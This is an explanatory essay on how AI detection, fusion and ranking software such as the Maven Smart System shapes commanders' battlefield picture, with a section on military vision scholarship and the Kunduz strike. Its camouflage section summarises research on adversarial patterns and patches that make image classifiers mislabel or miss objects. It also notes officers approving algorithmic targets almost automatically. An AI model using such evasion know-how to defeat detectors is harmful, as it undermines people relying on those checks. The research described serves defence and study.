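# How AI-mediated sensing and display change military commanders' understanding and control of the battlefield

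## Command, sensors and screens

A commander in a modern headquarters often follows a battle on a screen showing a map with blue symbols for friendly units, red symbols for hostile ones, and perhaps a yellow box around a vehicle in a live drone feed. Many of these marks represent things that nobody in the room has seen. Software generates them from satellite, drone, radar and radio intercept signals, assigning each a probable identity. It may also rank the weapons that could reach each target. The commander gives orders after looking at this display, which raises the question of how much the commander knows about the battlefield and how much of what happens next the commander controls.

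Armed forces use this software because they collect far more data than people can look at. In 2022 the commercial satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the Pentagon's main effort to deal with the problem, recalled that before such tools analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

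### Command, control and the loop

Command is the authority to decide what a force should do, along with responsibility for the result. Control is the work of keeping the force to that decision: sending orders, receiving reports, noticing that one unit is late and moving another to cover for it. In an older statement of US Army doctrine, *ADP 6-0 Mission Command (With No Changes)*, commanders combine "the art of command and the science of control". The Army later defined the two together, in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, as the authority and direction that a designated commander exercises over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. Computers came into headquarters mostly to help with control, by gathering reports and passing on orders more quickly, but a program that ranks targets or proposes a plan is much closer to command.

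The best-known model of how commanders decide is the OODA loop, devised by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. Boyd divided combat decisions into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A pilot observes another aircraft, orients by working out from training and experience what it is and what it is about to do, decides to turn, and turns. The turn changes the situation, so the pilot has to observe again. Whoever goes round the loop faster leaves the opponent responding to a situation that no longer exists, and much of the military enthusiasm for AI comes from this idea. But Boyd thought orientation shaped all the other stages, since what people expect affects what they notice. Software now does a growing part of the orienting. For example, when it labels an object on a map as a tank, it has interpreted the sensor data before the commander sees the map.

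Commanders have always had to act on poor information. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, compared the uncertainty around most military decisions to a fog, and later writers called it the "fog of war". False and contradictory reports contribute to this uncertainty as much as missing ones do, so adding sensors reduces it only if a person or program can tell reliable reports from unreliable ones.

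The traditional remedy is a map, which staff officers once updated by moving pins or drawing on clear plastic sheets as reports came in by radio. Each headquarters kept its own version. The map's digital successor, the common operating picture, is a single display of friendly forces, enemy forces and terrain that several headquarters use at once. Air and ground commanders no longer have to work from different maps, but they also share any mistake in the display.

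Decision-support software goes beyond display by sorting information and suggesting options to a person who formally decides. According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, such tools perform many tasks inside the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled display and targeting software. They fuse data, spot and track objects and people, draft and compare courses of action, match weapons to targets, estimate collateral damage and assess strikes afterwards. Automation varies by task, and RUSI's researchers stress that no algorithm simply turns raw data into an approved target.

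Discussions of military AI often focus on the person's role in such a cycle. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and carries out an action without human supervision.

A decision-support system has a human in the loop by definition, but how much the human decides can vary. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, relays one officer's description of rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." One of the main disputes in the field is whether this kind of approval amounts to "meaningful human control", the phrase that diplomats and campaigners use for more than nominal control over force.

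### The plan to connect everything

The US services bought their sensors and networks separately, often with incompatible data formats. Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors of all the services into a single network, according to *Report to Congress on Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022), a Congressional Research Service report published by USNI News. "All-domain" means land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Defence officials compare the goal with Uber, whose software matches a passenger with a suitable car nearby. The military version would match a target with a suitable weapon.

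The stated purpose, in the Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022), is to regain and keep "information and decision advantage" over adversaries. The plan has three steps:

- **Sense:** forces collect data from every domain and from friendly, hostile and neutral sources, combine it and share it.
- **Make sense:** people and software analyse the data to understand what is going on and to predict what the enemy will do. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Announces Classified JADC2 Implementation Plan, Unclassified Strategy*, this step requires AI and machine learning to process large volumes of data directly from the sensors.
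- **Act:** commanders decide and their forces carry out the decision. This takes resilient communications, and training that lets lower-level commanders decide for themselves when they need to.

Compared with Boyd's loop, the plan gives machine analysis much of the role Boyd gave to a person's orientation, and it has no separate step for deciding. The new names for the steps fit a plan that is mainly about speed, but they do not prove that officers decide less.

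Progress on JADC2, which is a concept rather than a single piece of equipment, has been uneven. The Pentagon later renamed it CJADC2, adding "Combined" to bring in allies. According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the effort and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals. Funding has gone to software that already works, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a companion battle-management platform, the Joint Fires Network.

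### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

Project Maven started in April 2017 with a narrower job, searching drone video. US drones were recording more than analysts could watch, and Cukor proposed using computer vision, software that picks out objects in images. For an early demonstration that cost $120,000, a start-up trained a model on unclassified drone footage until it could put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. By the end of 2017 the team had algorithms running in Somalia, where special operations troops found them useless and disconnected them. The algorithms became more helpful with further work, and during one raid they picked out a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections at that stage were wrong, according to Kraus, who cites Manson's book.

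Google supplied some of Maven's early algorithms. In 2018 its employees protested against the work, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Accounts of what happened next differ. AI News (2019), relaying a Business Insider story, reported that the data-analysis company Palantir had taken over the contract. The Intercept's *Defense Tech Startup Founded by Trump's Most Prominent Silicon Valley Supporters* (2019) named Anduril, Palmer Luckey's defence start-up, which had begun its own Maven work in 2018.

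The two stories are compatible because Maven involved several contracts and products. Anduril was developing a virtual-reality view of the front line, using sensors on the ground and on small drones. Palantir worked on the map display. Cukor had hoped that Google would build a "Google Earth for war", with a white dot that a user could click to get coordinates for a strike. After Google left, he rang Palantir and pitched the idea there, according to Manson in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. Several organisations, including Palantir and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, worked on a display from 2018, and Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System.

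Google's algorithms remained in use after the protest. They supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ran out in 2019, and another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Amazon and Microsoft also had a share of the work. Poulson (2023), in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, used public records to trace at least $50 million to the two companies, and called the claim that Palantir and Anduril had "taken over" from Google questionable. On this evidence, "Palantir replaced Google" is a fair summary for the display but a poor one for the image recognition.

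Project Maven is the programme, which still produces image-recognition models, while the Maven Smart System is the platform that displays those models' detections alongside other data. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the system publicly in March 2026. A user can turn an object in an image into a "detection" with a few clicks. The detection then moves into a workflow, and the software proposes ways to strike the object. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that staff had previously used eight or nine systems for this. Palantir has since added large language models, which let analysts question the system in ordinary English. Anthropic supplied these models, and fell out with the Pentagon in 2026 when it refused to drop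 its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did the most to turn the display into a targeting tool. It began testing Maven for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used the system to find possible targets and pass them to Ukrainian forces, carefully calling them "points of interest". It passed 267 on its busiest day. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 of the corps's staff matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 people. This staffing comparison is the strongest public figure in the military case for Maven, but it comes from exercises and measures how many people the work takes, not how often they are right.

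Maven has expanded quickly since then. In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). Combatant commands are the headquarters that run US operations in a region or for a function such as transport. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, and NATO acquired its own version of the system. By March 2026 every combatant command used Maven, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). That month the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make it a program of record, with a stable place in the budget, by the end of September.

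The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, according to Pentagon official James Mazol in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Mazol connected the increase with the war against Iran, in which US forces used the system for targeting.

The Marine Corps is an example of how the Maven Smart System has spread within one service. Until the autumn of 2026, the Corps' licence covered only certain commands, and only on the military's secret-level network. Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that since 1 October any authorised Marine in any unit, including the reserves, can get an account on whichever networks that person may use. Some 5,500 Marines had used the system in the month before an August training summit. The service's message on the change, quoted by Vincent (2026)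 in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, describes the platform as government-owned and contractor-operated, meaning that a company runs the software but the data belong to the Defense Department.

Poland, a US ally, also reportedly signed for Maven in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*), in a deal put at $300 million (Udinmwen, 2026, *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*). In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which needs less prompting than earlier software. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that established test methods cannot yet support broad claims about how such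 agents will behave in the field.

### Who studies these systems

Much of the critical writing on military AI comes from three academic fields. Researchers in critical security studies, a branch of international relations, ask who gets to define a threat or a target, and who gains power when a technology takes over part of that task. They read strategies, doctrine, speeches, contracts and records of UN negotiations. Scholars of visual culture study how people learn to treat certain kinds of image as proof. Their sources are drone footage, strike videos that armies release, films and artworks. Researchers in science and technology studies look at how people and devices work together, using observation, interviews, technical documents and transcripts from accident investigations. Most measurements of how people respond to a machine's advice come from experiments in psychology and human-factors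 research, outside these three fields.

Outsiders seldom see the systems in use. Maven's budget is secret, and the project has for years been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests. When DefenseScoop asked all 11 combatant commands about the system in 2026, most had little or nothing to add, and the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security. In November, on President Trump's orders, the office that runs Maven became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts wanted the office to publish as much as it had under its old name. Much of what scholars know about the screen therefore comes from demonstrations by the people who run it or sell it. One former senior defence official called Stanley's demonstration an "extended Palantir commercial" and complained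 that it had left viewers thinking, wrongly in the official's view, that AI was running the war in the Middle East.

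## How a sensor reading becomes a symbol on a commander's map

The few clicks in Stanley's demonstration come late in a longer process. Before an officer can click on anything, someone has pointed a sensor at the place, a program has found and labelled an object in the image, and more software has compared the result with what other sensors recorded. Each step discards information. Most of it is clutter that nobody wants, but people decided what would count as clutter beforehand, often far from the headquarters.

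### Collection and detection

A satellite passes over a place only at certain times, a drone's camera covers a narrow patch of ground, and radar picks up shape and movement but no colour. Objects outside this coverage cannot appear on the map. Commanders and intelligence staff choose the coverage when they task the sensors, which they send where they expect to find something. Contracts also determine part of the coverage. Maxar (2025) announced a deal to supply the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) with automated detections of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars at many specified locations. The NGA, which produces US intelligence from maps and images, took over Maven's image work in January 2023, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

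Some data may never leave the sensor. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the NGA, wants satellites to run detection software in orbit and filter their images before sending anything down. He argues that this saves bandwidth and keeps information flowing when an enemy disrupts communications. But analysts cannot go back to an image that the satellite never sent.

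The next step is detection. A classifier is a program that learns to sort images into categories by adjusting its internal numbers until its labels mostly match the ones people gave the same images. A detector also draws a box around each object. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, while director of the NGA, said in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* that a typical object fills about 0.02 per cent of a satellite's view. By comparison, a face at an automated passport gate fills about 80 per cent of the camera's view.

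People choose the categories a model is trained to detect. ExecutiveGov (2025) reported that Whitworth spoke of training models "for the pieces of equipment or even behaviors that we want to prioritize". A detector with a fixed list of categories will usually either miss an object that is not on the list or label it as something similar. People also choose the level of detail. Pierson notes that an analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, while a targeting team may have to tell a T-72 from a T-90, a later Russian model, because the difference can have legal consequences and affect escalation. Training a model to tell them apart requires labelled pictures of both tanks and of things that resemble them but are neither. Pierson says these negative examples often matter as much as the positive ones.

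Training data also go out of date. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the American models had not adapted to snow or to tanks, according to Manson (Bateman and Manson). Staff gathered new satellite images, and companies retrained the algorithms overnight on the column of vehicles heading for Kyiv. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, describes a milder case in which soldiers noticed that detection got worse as the weather changed, and developers improved the algorithm. Maven's users can also choose which algorithms to run on their data, so headquarters have some control at this step. But they have to notice a problem before they can fix it, which is hard because a detector that misses tanks in snow produces a map much like that of a place with few tanks.

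### Scores, thresholds and missing symbols

A conventional detector gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Users can safely read a score of 0.8 as an 80 per cent chance that the label is right only if developers have checked that about 80 per cent of labels with that score are right on images like the ones at hand. Dust or a new paint scheme can make more of the labels wrong without lowering the scores.

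The threshold is the score below which the software discards a box. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) tested eleven current vision models. It used the conventional threshold for each type of detector, which was 0.5 for those with a fixed list of labels and 0.3 for those that accept a label typed in ordinary words. These conventions come from research and commercial practice, not from the consequences of a mistake in war. The vision-language models in the test, which take written instructions about an image, returned boxes without scores, so an officer using one would have no threshold to adjust.

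Suppose, using invented numbers, that a region contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are missile launchers. With a loose threshold, the detector finds 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900 objects, so the map shows 95 true symbols and 198 false ones. With a stricter threshold, the detector finds 80 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of the other objects, so the map shows 80 true symbols and about 20 false ones.

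| Threshold | Launchers shown | False symbols | Share of symbols that are right | Launchers missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 95 | 198 | 32% | 5 |
| Stricter | 80 | about 20 | 80% | 20 |

Such a small share of the symbols are correct at the loose setting mainly because launchers are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were launchers, the same detector at the same setting would show 950 true symbols and 180 false ones, so 84 per cent would be correct. The share of detections that are wrong is therefore, alone, little guide to how good a detector is. More than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, but the detector could have been poor, or fairly good and searching for something uncommon.

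Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one reveals 15 more launchers and adds 178 false symbols, or about 12 for each extra launcher. Whether the extra launchers justify the false symbols depends on what happens to those symbols. An analyst who checks the image might delete one in about a minute, but a false symbol that nobody catches could lead to a strike that kills the people in a fuel lorry. The sensible threshold therefore depends on where the fighting is. Manson reports the argument that forces could tolerate more error in a sea battle, where civilian ships have had time to leave, than on land.

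This is a judgement about acceptable harm that one might expect a commander to make, but Pierson finds little US doctrine on how to handle confidence scores and uncertainty in operations. Without such doctrine, organisations tend to fall back on manual review. Pierson regards this as a reason for slow adoption, but the lack of doctrine also means that an engineer's default setting can replace a commander's decision.

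False symbols are also easier to find than missed launchers. An officer who doubts a symbol can open the image behind it and ask for another sensor to look. With the strict threshold, checking five symbols turns up one false one on average. The 20 missed launchers have no symbols to prompt a check and are scattered among some 9,900 unmarked objects, so a person checking those at random would have to examine about 500 to find one launcher. A headquarters can estimate how much its detector misses only by making such checks or by testing the detector on similar ground where it already knows what is there.

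Analysts also missed launchers before they had detection software, and the software may well reduce the number missed. If analysts in the example had time to examine only 2,000 of the 10,000 objects, and never made a mistake, they would find about 20 launchers on average, while the strict detector finds 80. Pierson concludes that machines should do the first search by default, with people scanning by hand only where there is a reason to. The numbers strongly support this, but staff who have examined a fifth of a region know that they have not looked at the rest. When a map shows symbols across the whole region, it is easier to forget that some launchers may be missing from it.

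### Fusion, ranking and the symbol

Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors into a track, a running record of one object's position, movement and probable identity. The software must first work out which reports belong together. If a drone's camera and a radar both detect a vehicle at the same crossroads within a few seconds, they have probably detected the same one. In heavy traffic, the software can merge two vehicles into one track or show one vehicle twice. Between sightings, it estimates where the object has gone, and it drops the track if too much time passes. Engineers choose how closely two reports must match and how long to keep a track without a new sighting. The combined identity can hide disagreements between the sensors, although Maven makes it easy to move from one type of sensor data to another, according to CSIS.

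Fusion is the best technical remedy for false symbols. Suppose the loose detector from the example is paired with a second sensor that has the same error rates. If the software requires both to flag an object, the map shows about 90 of the 100 launchers and only four false symbols, which is more launchers and fewer false symbols than the strict threshold produces. If a flag from either sensor is enough, the map shows nearly all 100 launchers, along with 392 false symbols. Someone therefore has to choose a rule for combining the sensors as well as a threshold for each.

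Agreement between sensors is good evidence only if their mistakes are unrelated. A well-built decoy has a launcher's shape and radar reflection, so it can deceive a camera and a radar at once. Two programs that learned from the same mislabelled images may also make the same errors. In such cases the second source adds little evidence, but the agreement still looks reassuring. Whitworth, who had worked in targeting for almost 36 years, told The Cipher Brief that a positive identification should rest on several overlapping sources. ExecutiveGov reported that he also accepted that the output of new models meant to detect threats, not just objects, would need some corroboration before anyone briefed a combatant commander or the president.

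Even after fusion, there is too much for people to look at. In MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025), Whitworth says AI helps the agency sift millions of detections each day. Ranking determines which of them people see first. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in MetaConstellation, another Palantir product, which combines data from satellites, radar, acoustic detectors, ship transponders and social media. According to Palantir, it can alert staff when the data meet rules the staff have written. A rule might, for example, call for an alert whenever an armoured vehicle comes within five kilometres of a certain bridge. Staff control the rules, but they write them in advance, and an object that meets no rule triggers no alert. Wood and colleagues warn that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without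 scrutiny, so such descriptions are best treated as claims about the design.

Maven ranks weapons for a chosen target by criteria that include time to strike, distance and fuel, according to CSIS. These criteria are easy to rank by because they can be measured, but no sensor measures whether an object is a lawful target. In Scarlet Dragon, the exercise series in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, staff identify and locate possible targets, then narrow them down to lawful ones before setting priorities, according to Probasco.

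When time is short, ranking an object near the bottom of a long list has much the same effect as scoring it below the threshold. Army leaders want units to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets, according to Breaking Defense (2025). If a cell of 20 people divided these equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. In one exercise, a targeting cell using Maven cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes. At that speed, a unit can hit a launcher that would have driven away before the old process ended, but it has less time to look at objects lower on the list.

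Finally, the software draws the symbol. Standard NATO symbols show identity by shape as well as colour. Hostile units get a diamond and friendly units a rectangle, and a broken outline can mark a suspected identity. Unless the designers chose to show more, a score of 0.51 produces the same diamond as a score of 0.97, and the map omits the second most likely label. Analysts can validate or correct labels in Maven, which removes false symbols but does not add objects that never received a label. Maven also limits the data each person sees by role and security clearance, as Probasco explains, so two officers may see different symbols for the same area.

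### Deep sensing

The US Army calls the long-range version of this process "deep sensing". Its October 2023 intelligence manual defines the term as collecting data beyond the division coordinated fire line to support targeting, understanding or decisions, according to Klonowska and van der Maarel in *Deep Sensing, the New Military AI?*. Artillery may fire beyond that line without further coordination. "Deep" refers to distance, and its resemblance to the "deep learning" behind most classifiers is a coincidence.

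The Army uses the term for two main projects. HADES, the High Accuracy Detection and Exploitation System, puts sensors on business jets that fly high enough to look far into enemy territory. The Army acquired the first aircraft, a Bombardier Global 6500, in November 2024. Project members want HADES to provide warnings, track important targets and establish "patterns of life", the regular movements of people and vehicles. TITAN, the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, is a ground station that combines data from space, aircraft and the ground for artillery units. Palantir leads the group of companies building it, which includes Anduril and Northrop Grumman.

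Klonowska, a researcher in international law, and van der Maarel, who teaches military ethics at the Netherlands Defence Academy, object to the name "deep sensing". They argue that systems collecting this much data need algorithms to filter it, interpret it and fill gaps with predictions. These algorithms raise legal questions that lawyers already ask about military AI, such as whether a commander working at the speed of these systems can still take the precautions that the law requires before an attack. A programme that officials present as a sensor may escape those questions, because sensing sounds like a step that comes before any judgement. The Asser Institute's *The quiet rise of 'deep sensing'* (2025), which summarises the argument, contrasts the passive observation that "sensing" suggests with systems that actively shape what soldiers perceive as a threat.

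The objection is right about how the systems work, since even a threshold involves interpretation. The suggestion that the label is a strategic move to deflect attention is less well supported. The Army's definition mentions targeting, and the word is part of TITAN's full name, so a lawyer who read past the slogan would quickly find the connection. The scholars' more modest point, that people who follow military AI might overlook a programme called a sensor, does not depend on anyone's motives.

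### Camouflage when the observer is a classifier

Camouflage traditionally weakens the signal that reaches an observer. Netting breaks up a vehicle's outline, and special coatings reduce its radar reflection. An army can also leave an object in plain view and cause a classifier to mislabel it. Armies have long done something similar to human observers with dummy tanks, but some patterns mislead a classifier even when anyone looking at the picture can see at once what is there.

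A human check is therefore a good defence against this kind of deception, as long as the person sees the original image. Someone who reviews only the map sees the classifier's mistake as an ordinary symbol, or sees nothing. This is part of the worry behind "de-visualisation", the idea that human sight plays a shrinking role in military decisions.

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make an image classifier label a range of ordinary pictures "ostrich". The same changes often fooled a second program trained on different pictures, so the fault was not limited to one program. In 2017 Brown and colleagues printed a patch that caused a classifier to label a banana a toaster, and Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles. In 2019 the Pentagon sought proposals for a research programme on defences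 against such manipulation.

Those results concern old models, and tricks that worked on them may not work now. In 2026, Liang and colleagues tested eleven current models on pictures, some of which showed people in shirts with patterns that other researchers had designed to defeat earlier detectors. The shirts had no effect, and each model found at least 95 per cent of the people wearing them.

New patterns made for the current models, however, caused failures in 18 to 78 per cent of cases for conventional detectors and 9 to 58 per cent for vision-language models, depending on the model. Liang and colleagues counted only images in which the model could still find the person behind a plain grey patch, so these figures reflect the effect of the pattern, not of covering part of the body. The ranges overlap so much that replacing one type of model with the other would not guarantee fewer failures.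 The tests used small models, and the researchers added the patterns digitally, with full access to each model, which an enemy would rarely have. The results show that the weakness persists, but not how often it would matter in the field.

How the models failed may matter more for a map than how often they failed. Most of the conventional detectors usually produced no box, while three of the vision-language models almost always produced one in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues consider the misplaced box more dangerous because it looks like a correct one, whereas other software can detect a missing box. That detection is possible in their test because every picture contained exactly one person. Over open country, no box is also the correct result for an empty field, so a missing box is as hard to notice as the 20 missing launchers. A misplaced box at least gives an analyst something to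 check, unless the system passes its coordinates straight to a weapon.

*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that find cars in aerial images. Every later count, track and alert depends on what the detector finds, but each site has its own camera angle, altitude and light, and often only a few hundred labelled images for training. The paper's hardened detector kept its confidence above 0.90 on ordinary images. Under attack, its confidence was up to 0.32 higher than with the best existing defences, and trials with real printed patches confirmed an improvement. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, 2026) finds that models which combine images and text also remain vulnerable to attack, and that hardening them during large-scale early training helps most.

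Making an image classifier more resistant to attack usually makes it less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared attack-resistant classifiers with standard ones on such pictures. In each of its tests, the ten most resistant models were 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate than the typical standard model. If the launcher detector lost that much accuracy, between 5 and 15 more launchers would go without a symbol on days when the enemy had attempted no deception.

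## What scholars mean by military vision

The word "see" can describe different activities. When engineers say that a detector "sees" a launcher, the detector has matched numbers against a pattern. An officer who says they see the launcher may be reading a symbol, such as a red diamond on a map, while an analyst who opens the original image is looking at the picture itself. Scholars of military vision have developed several concepts for telling these activities apart.

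### Virilio and the contest over perception

Many of the concepts go back to Paul Virilio, a French theorist of speed and technology. His *War and Cinema* (1984) argues that armies fight over perception as much as over territory. The side that finds the other first can choose when to fire, and a force that stays hidden is hard to hit. Armies therefore need a steady supply of images, much as they need fuel and ammunition, and Virilio called this supply the "logistics of perception". Cameras and weapons developed side by side. According to UMBAU's *Targeting as a Closed Circuit Operation*, an essay on the history of military imaging, aircraft first carried cameras and first bombed civilians when Italy invaded Libya in 1911.

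In *The Vision Machine* (1988), Virilio used the phrase "sightless vision" to describe a camera connected to a computer that interprets the scene itself, without producing a picture for anyone to watch. Such machines barely worked at the time. Pierson wants satellites that filter their own images in orbit, which would come close to what Virilio described. The later thesis that AI removes human seeing from war grows out of Virilio's worry about sightless vision.

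### Images that do a job

During the Gulf War of 1991, television showed footage from cameras in the noses of missiles. The footage ended when the missile hit. The German film-maker Harun Farocki (1944–2014) collected pictures like these in the video series *Eye/Machine* (2001–3). He called them operational images, meaning images that "are part of an operation" and do not represent an object for a viewer. A missile's guidance system might compare the camera's picture with a stored one and correct its course, whether or not anyone is watching. *Operational Images* (Parikka, 2023) quotes Farocki's remark that the military usually erased the tapes and reused them.

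An operational image can be one that people watch. A drone pilot watches live video throughout a flight, and the video is operational because the pilot steers by it. The film scholar Volker Pantenburg distinguished three senses of the term "operational image", which the film-maker Olivier Zuchuat sets out in the Harun Farocki Institut's *Operational images and images of operations* (2025). In the narrowest sense, the image is data in a technical process, and any visible picture is a by-product. In the instrumental sense, someone makes the image to carry out or assist an operation. In the broadest sense, the term covers any image that sets off an action, which seems to include effective advertisements.

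Parikka, a media theorist, applies the concept well beyond war. His opening example is a Harvard observatory station in Peru, which photographed the southern sky on glass plates from around 1890 and shipped the plates to Massachusetts. There Henrietta Swan Leavitt laid plates from different nights on top of each other and measured how the brightness of certain stars rose and fell. She found that, among these stars, one that is a magnitude brighter takes about three times as long to complete a cycle. Astronomers could use this rule to calculate distances in space. The plates mattered as a source of measurements, and hardly anyone looked at them as pictures.

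Parikka calls processes like this, in which images turn into tables, graphs and calculations, "invisual". The fused tracks on a commander's map are invisual too. *Death by Data* (Fitzgerald, 2025) describes how US forces in Afghanistan located people for drone strikes by picking up their mobile phone signals with pods on the drones. If a phone's location also counts as an operational image, the term becomes so broad that it is hard to say what distinguishes an image from other data.

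The literary scholar Anders Engberg-Pedersen extends the idea from images to imagined worlds. In *Machines of Articulation*, a published conversation (Agostinho, Engberg-Pedersen and Parikka, 2024), he argues that military institutions have used games, fiction and simulations to improve their fighting for about 250 years. Officers who have fought a simulated battle many times will tend to notice in a real one what they learned to look for. The simulation may therefore affect a real battle through what Boyd calls orientation, even though it guides no weapon.

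### Scopic regimes and the martial gaze

Farocki's concept applies to particular images, whereas a scopic regime is an established way of seeing, with its technology, habits and rules about what counts as visual proof. Saugmann (2019) notes in *Military techno-vision* that the historian Martin Jay brought the term into wide use in 1988, borrowing it from the film theorist Christian Metz. The anthropologist Allen Feldman's definition, quoted in an article on the website E-IR, includes the practices that establish the "credibility of visual acts and objects", so the term covers why people believe a picture as well as the equipment that made it.

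In *Visual power*, Maurer (2016) argues that the scopic regime, or way of seeing, of military drones presents violence as a form of man-hunting, an idea from the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou. Unlike a soldier in battle, who can hurt his enemy, a hunted person can only hide or run. A drone crew that follows a man for days from another continent is at no risk from him, and they study his daily routine mainly to work out where they could strike.

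The same machine can be used under different regimes, however. *Seeing like a Drone* (Zuev and Bratchford, 2018) distinguishes military, activist and tourist ways of using drone video. Ukrainian and Russian units have bought large numbers of the small DJI drones that people otherwise fly for fun, and an artillery battery can use one to film a trench.

Antoine Bousquet, a scholar of war and technology, uses the term "martial gaze" in *The Eye of War* (2018) for a longer historical development in military perception, which he traces from the telescope and linear perspective through mapping and radar to the drone. Armies learned to locate things by measuring them, and gunners could use the same measurements to aim. As sensors and weapons improve, perceiving a target and destroying it converge. The literary theorist Rey Chow made a similar claim about the nuclear age. As UMBAU summarises her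 argument, picturing and targeting become interchangeable when satellites can photograph any place on earth and missiles can reach it.

This is a better description of what armies can do than of what they do. US forces strike only a tiny fraction of what the NGA's software detects, because law, policy, ammunition supplies and doubt all limit which detections lead to strikes. Convergence also gives the other side a strong reason to hide, so Bousquet treats camouflage as part of the same history.

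### Professional vision at Kunduz

Charles Goodwin, a linguistic anthropologist, introduced the term "professional vision" in 1994 for the way members of an occupation learn to see what matters in their work. They learn this from each other, largely by pointing and talking. The concept is narrower than a scopic regime, so it allows for two groups of soldiers in the same military culture to read the same picture differently.

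Wilke (2017), in *Seeing and Unmaking Civilians in Afghanistan*, examines a night when this happened. In September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two NATO fuel lorries, which got stuck on a sandbank near Kunduz. The fighters invited villagers to take the fuel. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the German base nearby, followed events on video from an American bomber. When the bomber left to refuel, he falsely declared that troops were in contact with the enemy, which entitled him to more aircraft. Two American F-15E fighters arrived, and a receiver at the base showed their infrared video live.

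The pilots and the Germans were now watching the same pictures. The pilots put the number of people at 50 to 70, close to an earlier German estimate of about 70. The German air controller called them insurgents and, later, an imminent threat. One pilot repeated the word "hostile", then told his colleagues that he shouldn't have. The pilots asked several times what had happened to the lorry drivers, and offered to fly low over the crowd to scatter it before any bombing. The Germans refused. At 1:49 a.m. the pilots dropped two 500-pound bombs on the crowd.

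Wilke attributes the difference to what each group had learned to look for. The pilots had absorbed a recent order from the NATO commander, Stanley McChrystal, to limit air strikes and protect civilians. The Germans had lost soldiers that summer and feared that the Taliban would use the lorries as bombs. Klein also sorted people into insurgents and the "uninvolved", so anybody standing near the lorries counted as involved. The base first reported 56 dead, all Taliban, a figure its staff reached by assuming that 70 people were present and that the bombs had killed 80 per cent of them. Later investigations put civilian deaths as high as 113.

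Kunduz is an imperfect test of how people see because the Germans also had an Afghan informant on the phone, who reportedly told them that everyone there was Taliban. The two groups roughly agreed on what was visible but disagreed about who the people were and what they were about to do. Infrared video could not settle either question, and who died depended on how they were answered. The case is therefore better evidence about classification than about eyesight.

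*Tracking and Targeting* (Suchman, Follis and Weber, 2017), which discusses Wilke's study, describes military seeing as "highly formatted and constrained modes of professional vision", practised by people in different places and at different levels of a hierarchy. Some people's interpretations count for more than others'. At Kunduz, the pilots doubted that there was a threat but gave way when the controller told them that intelligence confirmed it.

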